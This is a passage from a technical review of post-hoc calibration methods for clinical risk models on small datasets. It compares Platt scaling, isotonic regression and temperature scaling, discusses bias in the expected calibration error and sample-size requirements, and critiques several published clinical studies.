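In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained ten kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from each of eight yes-or-no problems, two of them medical. For nine of the classifiers, they then repeatedly doubled the size of the calibration set, from 32 to 8,192 cases, and recorded the squared error on test cases over ten trials.

Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression for all nine classifiers when the calibration set was small, with the crossover somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases. From 1,000 cases on, isotonic regression was always as good or better. Whether either method helped at all depended on the base model:

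| Base model | Small calibration set | Large calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, boosted stumps, support vector machines | Correction helps, Platt scaling more | Both methods help about equally |
| Naive Bayes | Correction helps at almost every size | Isotonic regression helps more |
| Random forests, nearest neighbours | No benefit until the set is large enough | Correction helps |
| Neural networks, bagged trees, logistic regression | Correction does harm | Little or no benefit |

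The 2005 neural networks, unlike those of 2017, were well calibrated without correction, and correction helped them slightly on only one of the eight problems. They were small by later standards. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had also trained many networks and kept the best calibrated one for each problem, so a typical network of the time may have been somewhat less well calibrated.

Some of the harm to good models probably came from fitting Platt scaling to each model's output instead of its logits. They noticed that the sigmoid fitted these models' lowest and highest predictions poorly, moving them away from 0 and 1. If they had used logits, Platt scaling might have kept its lead over isotonic regression beyond 1,000 cases.

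The threshold of 1,000 cases also has to be converted into a number of events before it can guide a clinical study. On average, 27% of the cases in the eight problems were positive, so 1,000 cases included about 270 events. A hospital with an event rate of 3% would need about 9,000 patients to see that many. The learning curves also show only squared error, which understates how serious an error it is to predict a risk of exactly 0 for a patient who has the event.

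### Updating a clinical model on a small sample

Clinical statisticians have studied the same trade-off by updating published models. In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004) took a model of 30-day mortality after a heart attack, developed on 3,339 patients, and updated it on samples from a second study of 40,830 patients. The samples ranged from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths, and they tested each updated model on other patients. Refitting only the intercept or slope was preferable to refitting the effects of individual predictors. They advise refitting individual effects only on relatively large samples, and then shrinking the new effects towards their recalibrated values.

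Even updating only the intercept is imprecise on the smallest of these samples. With 14 deaths among 200 patients, the standard error of the intercept is 0.28, so if the true risk is 7%, the estimate will fall between 4.2% and 11.5% about 95% of the time.

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, tried closed testing, their stepwise method for choosing between updates, on three clinical models.

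| Outcome | Events in development set | Events in update sample | Calibration-in-the-large | Slope | Update chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 80 of 409 | 136 of 278 | 2.58 | 1.01 | Intercept |
| Death within six months of a brain injury | 517 of 2,259 | 281 of 822 | −0.01 | 1.25 | Complete refit |
| Serious infection in children with fever | 222 of 1,750 | 223 of 2,019 | −0.18 | 0.96 | Complete refit |

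The prostate model predicted odds about 13 times too low. An error that large shows up in almost any sample, and the procedure chose a new intercept at nearly every sample size tested. Refitting the whole model on all 278 men gave overconfident predictions, with a calibration slope of 0.86 after correction for overfitting. Refitting it on only the first 100 men made the overconfidence worse, with a slope of 0.76.

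In the brain injury example, mortality was higher than in the development set, but the average prediction was right because the predictors already accounted for the difference. The calibration slope was still 1.25, and the test for a new intercept and slope became significant only with about 660 patients, roughly 225 of whom had died. A moderate error in the slope can therefore go undetected in a sample that many hospitals would consider large. In the third example, the complete refit raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77, so a statistically significant improvement can still be too small to matter.

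Vergouwe and colleagues also ran simulations in which the original model was correct and needed no updating. With five events per predictor, the procedure updated the model in 7% to 8% of samples, close to the intended 5%. These simulations do not show how well the procedure chooses when the model does need correction, as in the lung transplant study, where the procedure did poorly.

### Where the calibration cases come from

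A hospital that adopts a published model can use all of its patients for recalibration. Researchers who build their own model need their patients for both training and calibration. Suppose they have 300 patients, 30 of whom had the event, and ten predictors that would give an AUC of 0.76 with unlimited training data. They could set aside a fifth of the patients for calibration. Or they could fit the map to the pooled held-out predictions from five-fold cross-validation (out-of-fold predictions) and train the final model on all 300 patients.

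A standard approximation for the calibration slope of an overfitted logistic regression is (χ² − k)/χ². Here k is the number of predictors, and χ² is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model with no predictors. It gives these rough figures:

| | A fifth set aside | Five-fold, out-of-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (events) for the final base model | 240 (24) | 300 (30) |
| Expected calibration slope before correction | 0.67 | 0.72 |
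| Patients (events) for the calibration map | 60 (6) | 300 (30) |
| Standard error of the fitted intercept | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |
| Standard error of the fitted slope | about 0.35 | about 0.16 |

Setting patients aside makes the base model more overconfident and leaves only six events to correct it with, so the fitted slope could fall anywhere from about 0 to 1.4. Out-of-fold predictions use every patient and cut both standard errors by more than half. The five copies of the model learn from only 240 patients each, which makes them slightly more overconfident than the final model, so the map corrects a little too much. The resulting error in the slope, 0.67 instead of 0.72, is much smaller than the standard error.

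Each part should have the same event rate. If one part of 60 patients happens to get 10 of the 30 events, the copy used to make predictions for that part learns from patients with an event rate of 8%, while the rate in the part itself is 17%.

The expected slope is also only an average. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) notes that the slope varies from one development sample to the next. With few patients, the model a researcher gets may therefore be much more overconfident than the table suggests. The paper proposes choosing a sample size that gives an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, instead of one that gives a slope of 0.9 in a typical sample.

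Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020) compared these options in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, using a flexible relative of isotonic regression that averages many nearly monotone step functions. In one experiment, they simulated 200 cases with known true probabilities and fitted the calibration map to a held-out tenth of the training data (about 18 cases), to the training cases themselves, or to predictions from repeated random splits, averaged in small groups. The table gives the mean squared distance between the calibrated and true probabilities.

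| Base model | Uncorrected | Held-out tenth | Training cases reused | Repeated splits, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| Support vector machine | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.039 |
| Random forest | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.092 | 0.039 |
| Neural network | 0.047 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 0.039 |

The held-out map made every model much worse. On six real datasets of 714 to 1,536 cases, with 64 to 138 cases held out, it improved calibration in only one of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Platt scaling did not improve the support vector machine's calibration on any of the six. The grouped predictions from repeated splits helped naive Bayes on all six datasets and the random forest on five, but made little difference to the other two models, which were already fairly well calibrated.

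Calibration maps fitted on held-out cases were riskier when one class was rare. Alasalmi and colleagues reduced one class of a letter-recognition dataset to as few as 25 cases. With 100 cases left in that class, correcting a random forest with a held-out map barely changed its squared error (0.021 before and 0.022 after) but raised its log loss from 0.171 to 1.100. A few confident errors can cause this, because they raise log loss sharply but have little effect on squared error.

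Random forests can provide predictions for unseen cases without extra training. Each tree learns from a random sample of the cases, so the trees that did not see a case can make an "out-of-bag" prediction for it. Alasalmi and colleagues found that maps fitted to these predictions worked well on the simulated data, but improved calibration on only one of the six real datasets and significantly worsened it on four. Fitting a very flexible map to predictions for unseen cases therefore does not ensure better calibration.

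Clinical statisticians often avoid the split with the bootstrap, which estimates how much a model has overfitted:

1. Draw 300 patients at random from the 300, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit the model to this sample, repeating every step of the original analysis.
3. Measure its performance on the sample and on the original 300 patients. The difference is the optimism.
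4. Repeat a few hundred times, and subtract the average optimism from the performance of the original model.

A plain logistic regression always has a calibration slope of 1 on its own sample, so the average slope of the bootstrap models on the original patients estimates how overconfident the model is. Researchers can multiply the model's weights by this slope and refit the constant, which corrects the overconfidence without holding out any patients. Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, recommend this kind of bootstrap correction for estimating how well a logistic regression will perform on new patients.

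A model that is already well calibrated may be better left alone. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) used a fifth of each of nine credit datasets for calibration, and the smallest dataset had 1,000 rows. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration improved badly calibrated models but could raise the ECE of good ones, especially when a flexible map was fitted to a small calibration set. Equally accurate models then also disagreed more often about whether an individual applicant would default. Cavus fitted Platt scaling to probabilities, which may explain part of the harm from that method.

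### A perfect score on the wrong cases

Researchers sometimes fit a calibration map and measure the ECE on the same patients. With isotonic regression, the ECE is then always zero, because patients with the same calibrated risk share a bin and that risk is the observed frequency among them. In the example of eight patients, the calibrated risks were 0, 0.5 and 1, and the observed frequencies were 0 of 2, 2 of 4 and 2 of 2. The ECE is 0, but eight patients are too few to trust those risks for a new patient.

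In *Justifying model complexity*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to detect painful stimuli during surgery, using recordings from 101 operations. With ten bins, its ECE was 0.151 without correction, 0.051 after Platt scaling and 0.000000007 after isotonic regression.

The paper's methods section describes fitting the isotonic map to the network's raw outputs but does not mention a separate set of cases for the fit. The reported ECE is strong evidence that there was none. The recordings cover about 18,500 minutes, or roughly 220,000 five-second windows. On that many new windows, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.001 or more by chance, which is over 100,000 times the reported value. The AUC also rose from 0.649 to 0.663 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the cases used for the fit, but on new cases it lowers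 the AUC more often than it raises it.

Lee and colleagues could not apply Platt scaling to eight operations because the first ten minutes did not include both painful and painless windows. This suggests that they fitted it on those ten minutes and tested it on the rest. If so, the paper's conclusion that isotonic regression calibrated significantly better than Platt scaling comes from testing isotonic regression on the cases used to fit it and Platt scaling on new ones, which is a harder test.

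### How chance inflates the ECE

Measuring the ECE on new patients removes that problem but leaves another. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, all its risks lie near 30%, and researchers test it on 200 patients in ten bins of 20. The observed frequency in each bin has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/20) = 0.10. The ECE averages the absolute gaps, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is 0.8 standard deviations, so the ECE comes out at about 0.08 for a model with no error at all. With B equal bins and n patients, the general formula is

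ECE from chance ≈ 0.8 × √(B × p(1 − p)/n)

The table gives this chance level for ten equal bins, computed exactly where the bins are small.

| Test patients | Risks near 3% | Risks near 10% | Risks near 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

With 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, the ECE expected by chance alone is larger than the risk itself. Chance variation also makes real calibration errors hard to detect. If a model predicts 30% for patients whose true risk is 25%, its ECE on 200 patients is about 0.087, compared with 0.080 for a perfectly calibrated model.

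Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating predictions whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. When a bin's true gap is zero, chance can only increase the measured gap, whereas when the true gap is large, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, and the effects cancel. Post-hoc calibration aims to bring the true gaps close to zero, so the ECE is least reliable for the models that calibration has improved most.

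Binning can also hide errors. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2019 that with unlimited data a binned ECE cannot exceed the true calibration error. Using fewer bins hides more of the error, but using more makes the estimate noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases have less bias than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa derived upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), and used them to find the number of bins that minimizes the bias.

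The bias can change which calibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling on ten image networks. The method with the lowest standard ECE also had the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for only three networks. With their own version of ECE, which uses as many equal-sized bins as it can while the observed frequencies keep rising from bin to bin, the best method was the same for seven. They estimated the true error from curves fitted to the same networks' predictions, so that estimate is also imperfect.

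Another remedy is to subtract the part that chance explains. For squared gaps, the debiased contribution of bin m is

(oₘ − pₘ)² − oₘ(1 − oₘ)/(nₘ − 1)

where oₘ is the observed frequency, pₘ the predicted risk, which is the same for everyone in the bin in this simple version, and nₘ the number of patients. If 8 of 20 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.24/19 = 0.013. The result is slightly negative, so a gap of ten percentage points in a bin of 20 is no evidence of miscalibration. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that a debiased estimate of this kind is approximately normally distributed in large samples, which allows researchers to report a range along with the estimate.

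Smooth estimators avoid the jumps that occur at the edges of bins. The Integrated Calibration Index measures the distance to a smooth curve. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, by Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, divides each case among neighbouring bins, giving the nearest the most weight. This version was designed for training because it changes gradually with the predictions. With either method, an average absolute distance is still above zero by chance. Berta and colleagues add that smooth estimators might favour smooth calibration maps, much as binned ones favour binning.

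### How many events a check needs

Clinical guidance bases sample size on the number of events. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, suggested at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to test a published model. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six models on repeated samples from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a preference for more than 250 patients with the event and more than 250 without it, to detect small but important changes in performance.

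Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how much calibration estimates can vary below these numbers. They simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts deterioration in patients in hospital with covid-19, with the model perfectly calibrated in each. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The estimated calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30% for patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% for a predicted risk of 90%. Researchers relying on any one of these studies could have recalibrated a model that was already perfectly calibrated.

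Riley and colleagues treat the rules of thumb as only a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. The calculation uses the expected event rate, the expected spread of predictions and the desired width of the confidence intervals. For the covid-19 model, they wanted an interval 0.22 wide around the ratio of observed to expected events and one 0.3 wide around the calibration slope. Under their assumptions, the first requires about 420 patients and the second about 950, of whom about 410 would deteriorate.

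The precision of the slope estimate depends on how widely the predictions are spread as well as on the number of events. For a model that predicts 1% for 45% of patients, 3% for another 45% and 20% for the rest, an equally narrow interval around the slope requires about 3,300 patients but only about 125 events, because the predictions are more widely spread on the logit scale and each event gives more information about the slope. These calculations are for checking a model, and Riley and colleagues do not address how many patients are needed to update one.

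Few small studies can reach such numbers, but they can report measures that lose less information than the ECE. The simplest, a comparison of expected with observed events, is often the most sensitive. In the example of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 30% and a true risk of 25%, the model predicts 60 events and about 50 occur. That gap is 1.5 standard deviations, whereas the ECE rises by only about a third of a standard deviation. Calibration-in-the-large and the calibration slope, each with a confidence interval, therefore show more than a binned average. A smooth calibration curve with a confidence band shows where the remaining errors may lie.

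A researcher who still wants to report an ECE can estimate how large it would be by chance if the model were perfectly calibrated. This involves simulating outcomes many times from the model's predicted risks, computing the ECE each time, and comparing the observed ECE with the simulated values. For 200 patients with risks near 30%, about 95% of the simulated values fall below 0.11, so an observed ECE of 0.09 would be within the range expected by chance.

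To judge whether a calibration map helped, researchers can report the change in Brier score or log loss on the same test patients, with a confidence interval. Much of the noise cancels because both sets of predictions are scored against the same outcomes. In the example, changing the predictions from 30% to 25% improves the Brier score by 0.0025 on average, with a standard error of 0.003, compared with 0.012 for the Brier score on its own. Showing this improvement reliably would still take more than 1,000 patients.

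When researchers use the same 300 patients to train the base model, fit the map and check it, they have to repeat the training and fitting within each round of validation. In nested cross-validation, they hold out a fifth of the patients, produce out-of-fold predictions for the other 240, fit the map to those predictions and test the result on the 60 held out. They repeat this for each fifth and pool the results, so no map is tested on patients used to fit it. The pooled check still includes only 30 events, so its confidence intervals should be wide.

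## What happens on clinical datasets with a few thousand patients or fewer?

We can observe whether a patient had the event but not their true risk, so studies of real patients cannot show exactly how wrong a model's predictions are. Ebrahim simulated patients with known true risks and built models on 200 to 3,000 of them. Even with 3,000 patients, the models were often not well calibrated, and recalibration helped only under certain conditions. Most published clinical studies of post-hoc calibration have fewer than 3,000 patients, and chance explains many of the differences they report.

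### A simulation with known true risks

Ebrahim registered the protocol, including the rules for calling one model better than another, before the main run. The 48 core scenarios combine three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%), four development sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients) and four relationships between the predictors and the risk. One relationship is linear on the logit scale, and the others add curves, interactions between predictors or an asymmetry. The core scenarios use eight predictors, and the true risks would give an AUC of about 0.8. Ten further scenarios vary the predictors or the amount of curvature.

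Each scenario repeats the same steps 150 to 500 times:

1. Simulate a development set and build every model on it.
2. Predict the risks of at least 1,000 new patients.
3. Compare the predictions with the true risks, using the calibration slope, calibration-in-the-large and the ICI, the average gap between the predicted risks and a smooth calibration curve.

Three of the models are tabular foundation models: TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2. The main comparison is with Firth logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC).

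Ordinary logistic regression exaggerates the effects of predictors when events are few. If the predictors perfectly separate patients who had the event from those who didn't, the fitted effects become infinite. Firth's penalty removes most of the exaggeration and keeps the effects finite. It is equivalent to adding half an artificial event and half an artificial non-event for every fitted number, which raises the average predicted risk when the event is rare. With 200 patients, six events and nine fitted numbers, the average could rise from 3% to between 4% and 5%. The intercept correction then refits the constant so that the average predicted risk again equals the observed event rate.

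### How often 3,000 patients were enough

Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the true average (0.3 points at a 3% event rate), its calibration-in-the-large was within 0.1 of zero, and its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. The table gives the share of 3,000-patient development sets that produced such a model. The ranges cover the four relationships between predictors and risk.

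| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

Random variation in the number of events explains much of the poor result at a 3% event rate. A sample of 3,000 patients contains 90 events on average, but the number typically varies by about nine. FLIC matches its average prediction to the observed event rate, so it meets the first condition only if the sample has between 81 and 99 events, which happens about two thirds of the time. Some of those samples still fail because of errors in the slope.

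Ebrahim considered a development size sufficient if at least 80% of samples gave a weakly calibrated model. At event rates of 3% and 10%, no model met this standard at any size. At 30%, six combinations of model and relationship narrowly met it with 3,000 patients.

Boosted trees with Platt scaling had the same difficulty. Ebrahim tuned them by five-fold cross-validation, fitted Platt scaling to the logits of the out-of-fold predictions and retrained the trees on all the patients. This uses the data efficiently, but with 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, at most half of the samples gave a weakly calibrated model. At a 30% event rate, the trees missed the 80% standard in at least three of the four relationships. With 200 patients and a 3% event rate, the procedure failed so often that Ebrahim excluded those results from the comparisons.

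### Where the foundation models helped

The foundation models had an advantage over FLIC mainly in the smallest samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, so it was clearly overconfident. TabICLv2's was between 0.83 and 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident, with median slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 across the samples of 200 and 500 patients. At a 3% event rate, FLIC's median slope fell to 0.53 in the straight-line scenario, even though its form was exactly right there.

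Under the registered rules, TabPFN-3.5 had a lower ICI than FLIC in four of the 48 core scenarios, all with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, and the two were equivalent in the other 44. Ebrahim concludes that these models are not a shortcut to calibration.

The foundation models did better in Ebrahim's 1,000 random designs, which had 4 to 30 predictors, event rates of 2% to 40% and 150 to 4,000 patients. Depending on the model, their ICI was lower than FLIC's by more than 0.01 in 25% to 38% of these designs and higher by that margin in none. Most of the gains came in small samples with many predictors, which are common in clinical research. But at 3,000 patients, the statistical model that Ebrahim fitted to the random designs predicted small losses. Its predictions agreed with only 12 to 15 of the 48 core results for each foundation model, so conclusions based on eight predictors may not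 hold for other datasets.

### A temperature set by the developers

TabICLv2 did badly in large samples mainly because of its built-in temperature of 0.9, while TabPFN-3.5 uses a temperature of 1. Dividing every logit by 0.9 turns a risk of 10% into 8.0% and a risk of 3% into 2.1%. In Ebrahim's simulation with 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, TabICLv2 predicted an average risk of about 2.4%.

Ebrahim also swapped the two models' temperatures at a 10% event rate. With 3,000 patients, TabICLv2 was weakly calibrated in 62% to 71% of samples at a temperature of 1, compared with 8% to 13% at 0.9. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved its integrated calibration index (ICI). Lowering TabPFN-3.5's temperature from 1 to 0.9 worsened its calibration-in-the-large in five of eight scenarios, and the results were inconclusive in the other three.

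Temperature scaling would suit TabICLv2 unusually well, because a temperature of about 1.11 would largely undo the model's built-in temperature. Ebrahim did not fit temperatures to any of the models, so the experiment shows only how much harm a badly chosen temperature can do when events are uncommon.

### Recalibrating on 100 or 500 patients

Ebrahim recalibrated FLIC and the foundation models on another 100 or 500 patients from the same population, using intercept refitting, logistic recalibration (Platt scaling on logits) or isotonic regression.

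The benefit of recalibrating on 500 patients depended on how poor the original model was. A model developed on 200 patients at a 3% event rate using Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC) had an integrated calibration index (ICI) of 0.0190 in the straight-line scenario, and logistic recalibration reduced it to 0.0084. For models developed on 500 patients, refitting the intercept, or the intercept and slope, left the ICI unchanged or lowered it slightly.

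With only 100 recalibration patients, every method made the models developed on 500 patients worse. In the straight-line scenario at a 10% event rate, logistic recalibration raised the ICI of TabPFN-3.5 from 0.0153 to 0.0346, so its predictions were wrong by about 3.5 percentage points on average. At that event rate, a sample of 100 patients contains about ten events, and sampling error in the intercept alone would move the predictions by about two percentage points. At a 3% event rate, about one in 20 samples of 100 patients contains no events, so no recalibration map can be fitted.

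Isotonic regression was the worst of the three methods with both 100 and 500 recalibration patients. It had looked competitive with Platt scaling on Brier score in the large tabular benchmarks, but most of those datasets had more events.

Recalibration also harmed models that were already well calibrated. For FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 developed on 3,000 patients, logistic recalibration on 500 other patients raised the integrated calibration index (ICI) by 0.004 to 0.011. Before recalibration, FLIC's ICI at a 10% event rate was only 0.006 to 0.009. Recalibration replaced an average risk learned from 3,000 patients with one learned from 500. TabICLv2's ICI rose less, by at most 0.005, probably because recalibration also corrected its built-in temperature.

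Ebrahim recalibrated models only if they failed Cox's test, which checks whether the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. He recalibrated each failing model on 500 patients and raised a warning if a second test still found miscalibration. Of the models that received a warning, 86% to 88% were still inadequately calibrated. But only 47% to 52% of the recalibrated models without a warning were adequately calibrated, so passing the second test was weak evidence of adequate calibration.

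### When the event rate changes

Recalibration helped much more when the test patients came from a different population. Ebrahim also used four real clinical datasets, drawing 100 development samples of each size and testing the models on patients from other countries, hospitals or groups. In two of the comparisons, the event rate differed sharply between the development and test patients. Among stroke patients, 80% in the United Kingdom had died or were dependent on others after six months, compared with 55% elsewhere. Among patients admitted with sepsis, 4.9% of the development group died in hospital, compared with 19% of the test group, who met a stricter definition of sepsis.

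Every model was badly miscalibrated for both stroke and sepsis, including boosted trees already Platt-scaled on the original population. Calibration-in-the-large was between −1.1 and −1.5 for stroke and between 1.2 and 1.5 for sepsis, close to the −1.19 and 1.52 that the event-rate formula gives. Adding development patients did not help, because they came from the wrong population.

Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the ICI of FLIC and the foundation models from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023 for stroke, and from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033 for sepsis. With 100 local patients, the improvement was smaller. Temperature scaling would have been a poor substitute because it only moves risks towards or away from 50%.

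FLIC can do worse on the real datasets than in the simulation. In a further test, Ebrahim kept the real patients' measurements but generated outcomes from a known risk formula with a curve and an interaction. With 3,000 patients from a trial of bleeding after injury, FLIC's median slope was 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the simulation.

These results have some important limits:

- The margins for calling two models equivalent are wide. At event rates of 10% and 30%, ICI differences of up to 0.01 count as equivalent. In 12 of the 48 core scenarios, even the true risks themselves counted as no better than FLIC.
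- Ebrahim is the only author, and also developed the second test in the recalibration rule and the software for all the tests.
- Changes to the registered plan make the analyses of real data exploratory.

### Published clinical studies

Chance makes it hard to compare calibration methods in published studies, even fairly large ones. Chakraborty and Bashar (2026), in *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, used survey data on 9,813 American children who had been diagnosed with asthma, 65.6% of whom still had it. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,638 children and measured the ECE for current asthma on 2,808 others.

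| Base model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Penalized logistic regression | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Support vector machine | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Platt scaling raised the ECE of four of the five models, and isotonic regression lowered it for three. Chakraborty and Bashar conclude that isotonic regression worked best, particularly for the random forest. But with 2,808 test cases and models this accurate, chance alone produces an ECE of roughly 0.01, so the uncorrected models had little error to remove. The Brier scores hardly changed either. Isotonic regression improved only the support vector machine's, from 0.080 to 0.077, and the random forest's rose from 0.072 to 0.073. The harm Platt scaling did to XGBoost and the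 support vector machine is more likely to be real. Fitting the sigmoid to probabilities instead of logits could explain it, but Chakraborty and Bashar do not specify which they used.

In a smaller dataset, isotonic regression did worse. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate*, predicted relapse within three years for 510 patients with an aggressive lymphoma, 181 of whom relapsed. They trained on 340 patients and tested on the other 170, repeating this over 500 random splits. They fitted the calibration maps to out-of-fold predictions for the 340 training patients. The table gives the median Brier score, then the median of the largest gap in any bin, in percentage points.

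| Base model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.212 / 34 | 0.189 / 22 | 0.208 / 40 |
| Random forest | 0.201 / 27 | 0.192 / 21 | 0.201 / 28 |
| Support vector machine | 0.194 / 24 | 0.192 / 22 | 0.205 / 30 |
| Logistic regression | 0.188 / 20 | 0.189 / 21 | 0.204 / 32 |
| Neural network | 0.184 / 20 | 0.186 / 21 | 0.211 / 41 |

Platt scaling helped the three poorly calibrated models and slightly worsened the other two. Isotonic regression raised the largest gap for all five models and gave each a worse Brier score than Platt scaling did. Fan and colleagues found its errors were largest at high predicted risks and attribute this to overfitting, because there were few relapses at those risks. They also tried a non-decreasing polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients, which did about as well as Platt scaling.

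After Platt scaling, all five models had an ECE of about 9%. Assuming ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 8% on 170 such patients, so the results are not enough to tell whether any calibration error remained. Repeating the split 500 times averages out chance differences between splits, but not the effect of which 510 patients the hospital happened to treat.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) reports the same weakness of isotonic regression on 15 datasets, not all of them medical. Before correction, 6 of the 15 XGBoost models had dangerously high confidence by the paper's own measure. Platt scaling reduced the number to 3, while isotonic regression increased it to 11 because its end steps give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

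Calibration can bring a large improvement when the base model has a large error. In *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics*, Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026) trained a model on measurements computed from scans to distinguish a remaining or returning brain tumour from the effects of treatment. They trained the model and fitted the calibration map on 179 examinations, then tested on 45 examinations from 34 other patients. Only 13 of those 45 showed treatment effects alone.

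| Predictions | ECE (95% interval) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.275 (0.227 to 0.396) | 0.229 | 0.650 |
| Platt scaling | 0.084 (0.046 to 0.218) | 0.132 | 0.407 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.077 (0.037 to 0.193) | 0.127 | 0.611 |
| 71% for everyone | – | 0.205 | 0.601 |

The original probabilities scored worse than a constant prediction of the same risk for everyone (last row, calculated from the share of test examinations with a tumour). Christodoulou and colleagues had weighted the classes equally during training although 79% of the training examinations showed a tumour, which probably pulled the predictions towards 50%. Platt scaling corrected most of this error, but how much remained is uncertain because the interval for the ECE extends to 0.218. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score but a log loss worse than the constant prediction's, which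 suggests that it made a confident wrong prediction for at least one examination.

The smallest study had too few people to show much either way. Kaufhold, Bartolomaeus and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning identifies microbiome and clinical predictors of sustained weight loss*, used data from 38 healthy adults to build a model that predicts who keeps weight off after a five-day fast. They tried to recalibrate it with Platt scaling and isotonic regression on two other groups of 34 and 47 people, repeatedly fitting each method to 80% of a group and testing it on the rest. Each fit therefore used at most 38 people, and each test fewer than ten. Neither method improved calibration. The researchers suggest that the remaining error in the first group reflects a different share of responders or other differences in the data. But Platt scaling's intercept can correct for a different share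 of responders if there are enough people to estimate it.

None of these four studies tested temperature scaling. *A lightweight deep learning framework* for diagnosing leishmaniasis, a parasitic skin disease, did, but its data are microscope slides rather than tables. *A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis* reports these results:

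| Predictions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.156 | 0.084 |
| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.023 | 0.030 |

The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 152 slides, only nine of them free of parasites. The model missed 12% of the infected slides and raised no false alarms, so its probabilities of infection were too low overall. Platt scaling could raise them all with its intercept, but temperature scaling could not move any missed slide above 50%. After temperature scaling, the Brier score was still worse than the 0.056 from predicting the infection rate for every slide. Platt scaling classified all nine uninfected slides as infected. Nine slides are too few to show much about how the methods would treat uninfected patients elsewhere.

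The table shows how little data the four studies of clinical measurements had for fitting and testing.

| Study | Cases for fitting the map | Test cases | Test cases with the rarer outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood asthma | 1,638 | 2,808 | 958 |
| Lymphoma relapse | 340 | 170 | about 60 |
| Brain tumour scans | 179 | 45 | 13 |
| Weight loss after fasting | at most 38 | fewer than 10 | 4 or fewer |

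According to *External validation of clinical prediction models*, even 200 patients with the event and 200 without can give imprecise estimates of calibration. Only the asthma study exceeds that. The other studies are large enough to detect a large error, such as that of naive Bayes or the class-weighted brain tumour model, and to show that a simple calibration map removes most of it. They are too small to rank methods with similar results or to establish that a corrected model is well calibrated.

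### Preventing miscalibration when building the model

Researchers with few patients can also try to make the model less overconfident in the first place. Shrinkage methods pull the predictors' effects towards zero while fitting them. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the effects β that maximize

log-likelihood − λ × Σⱼ βⱼ²

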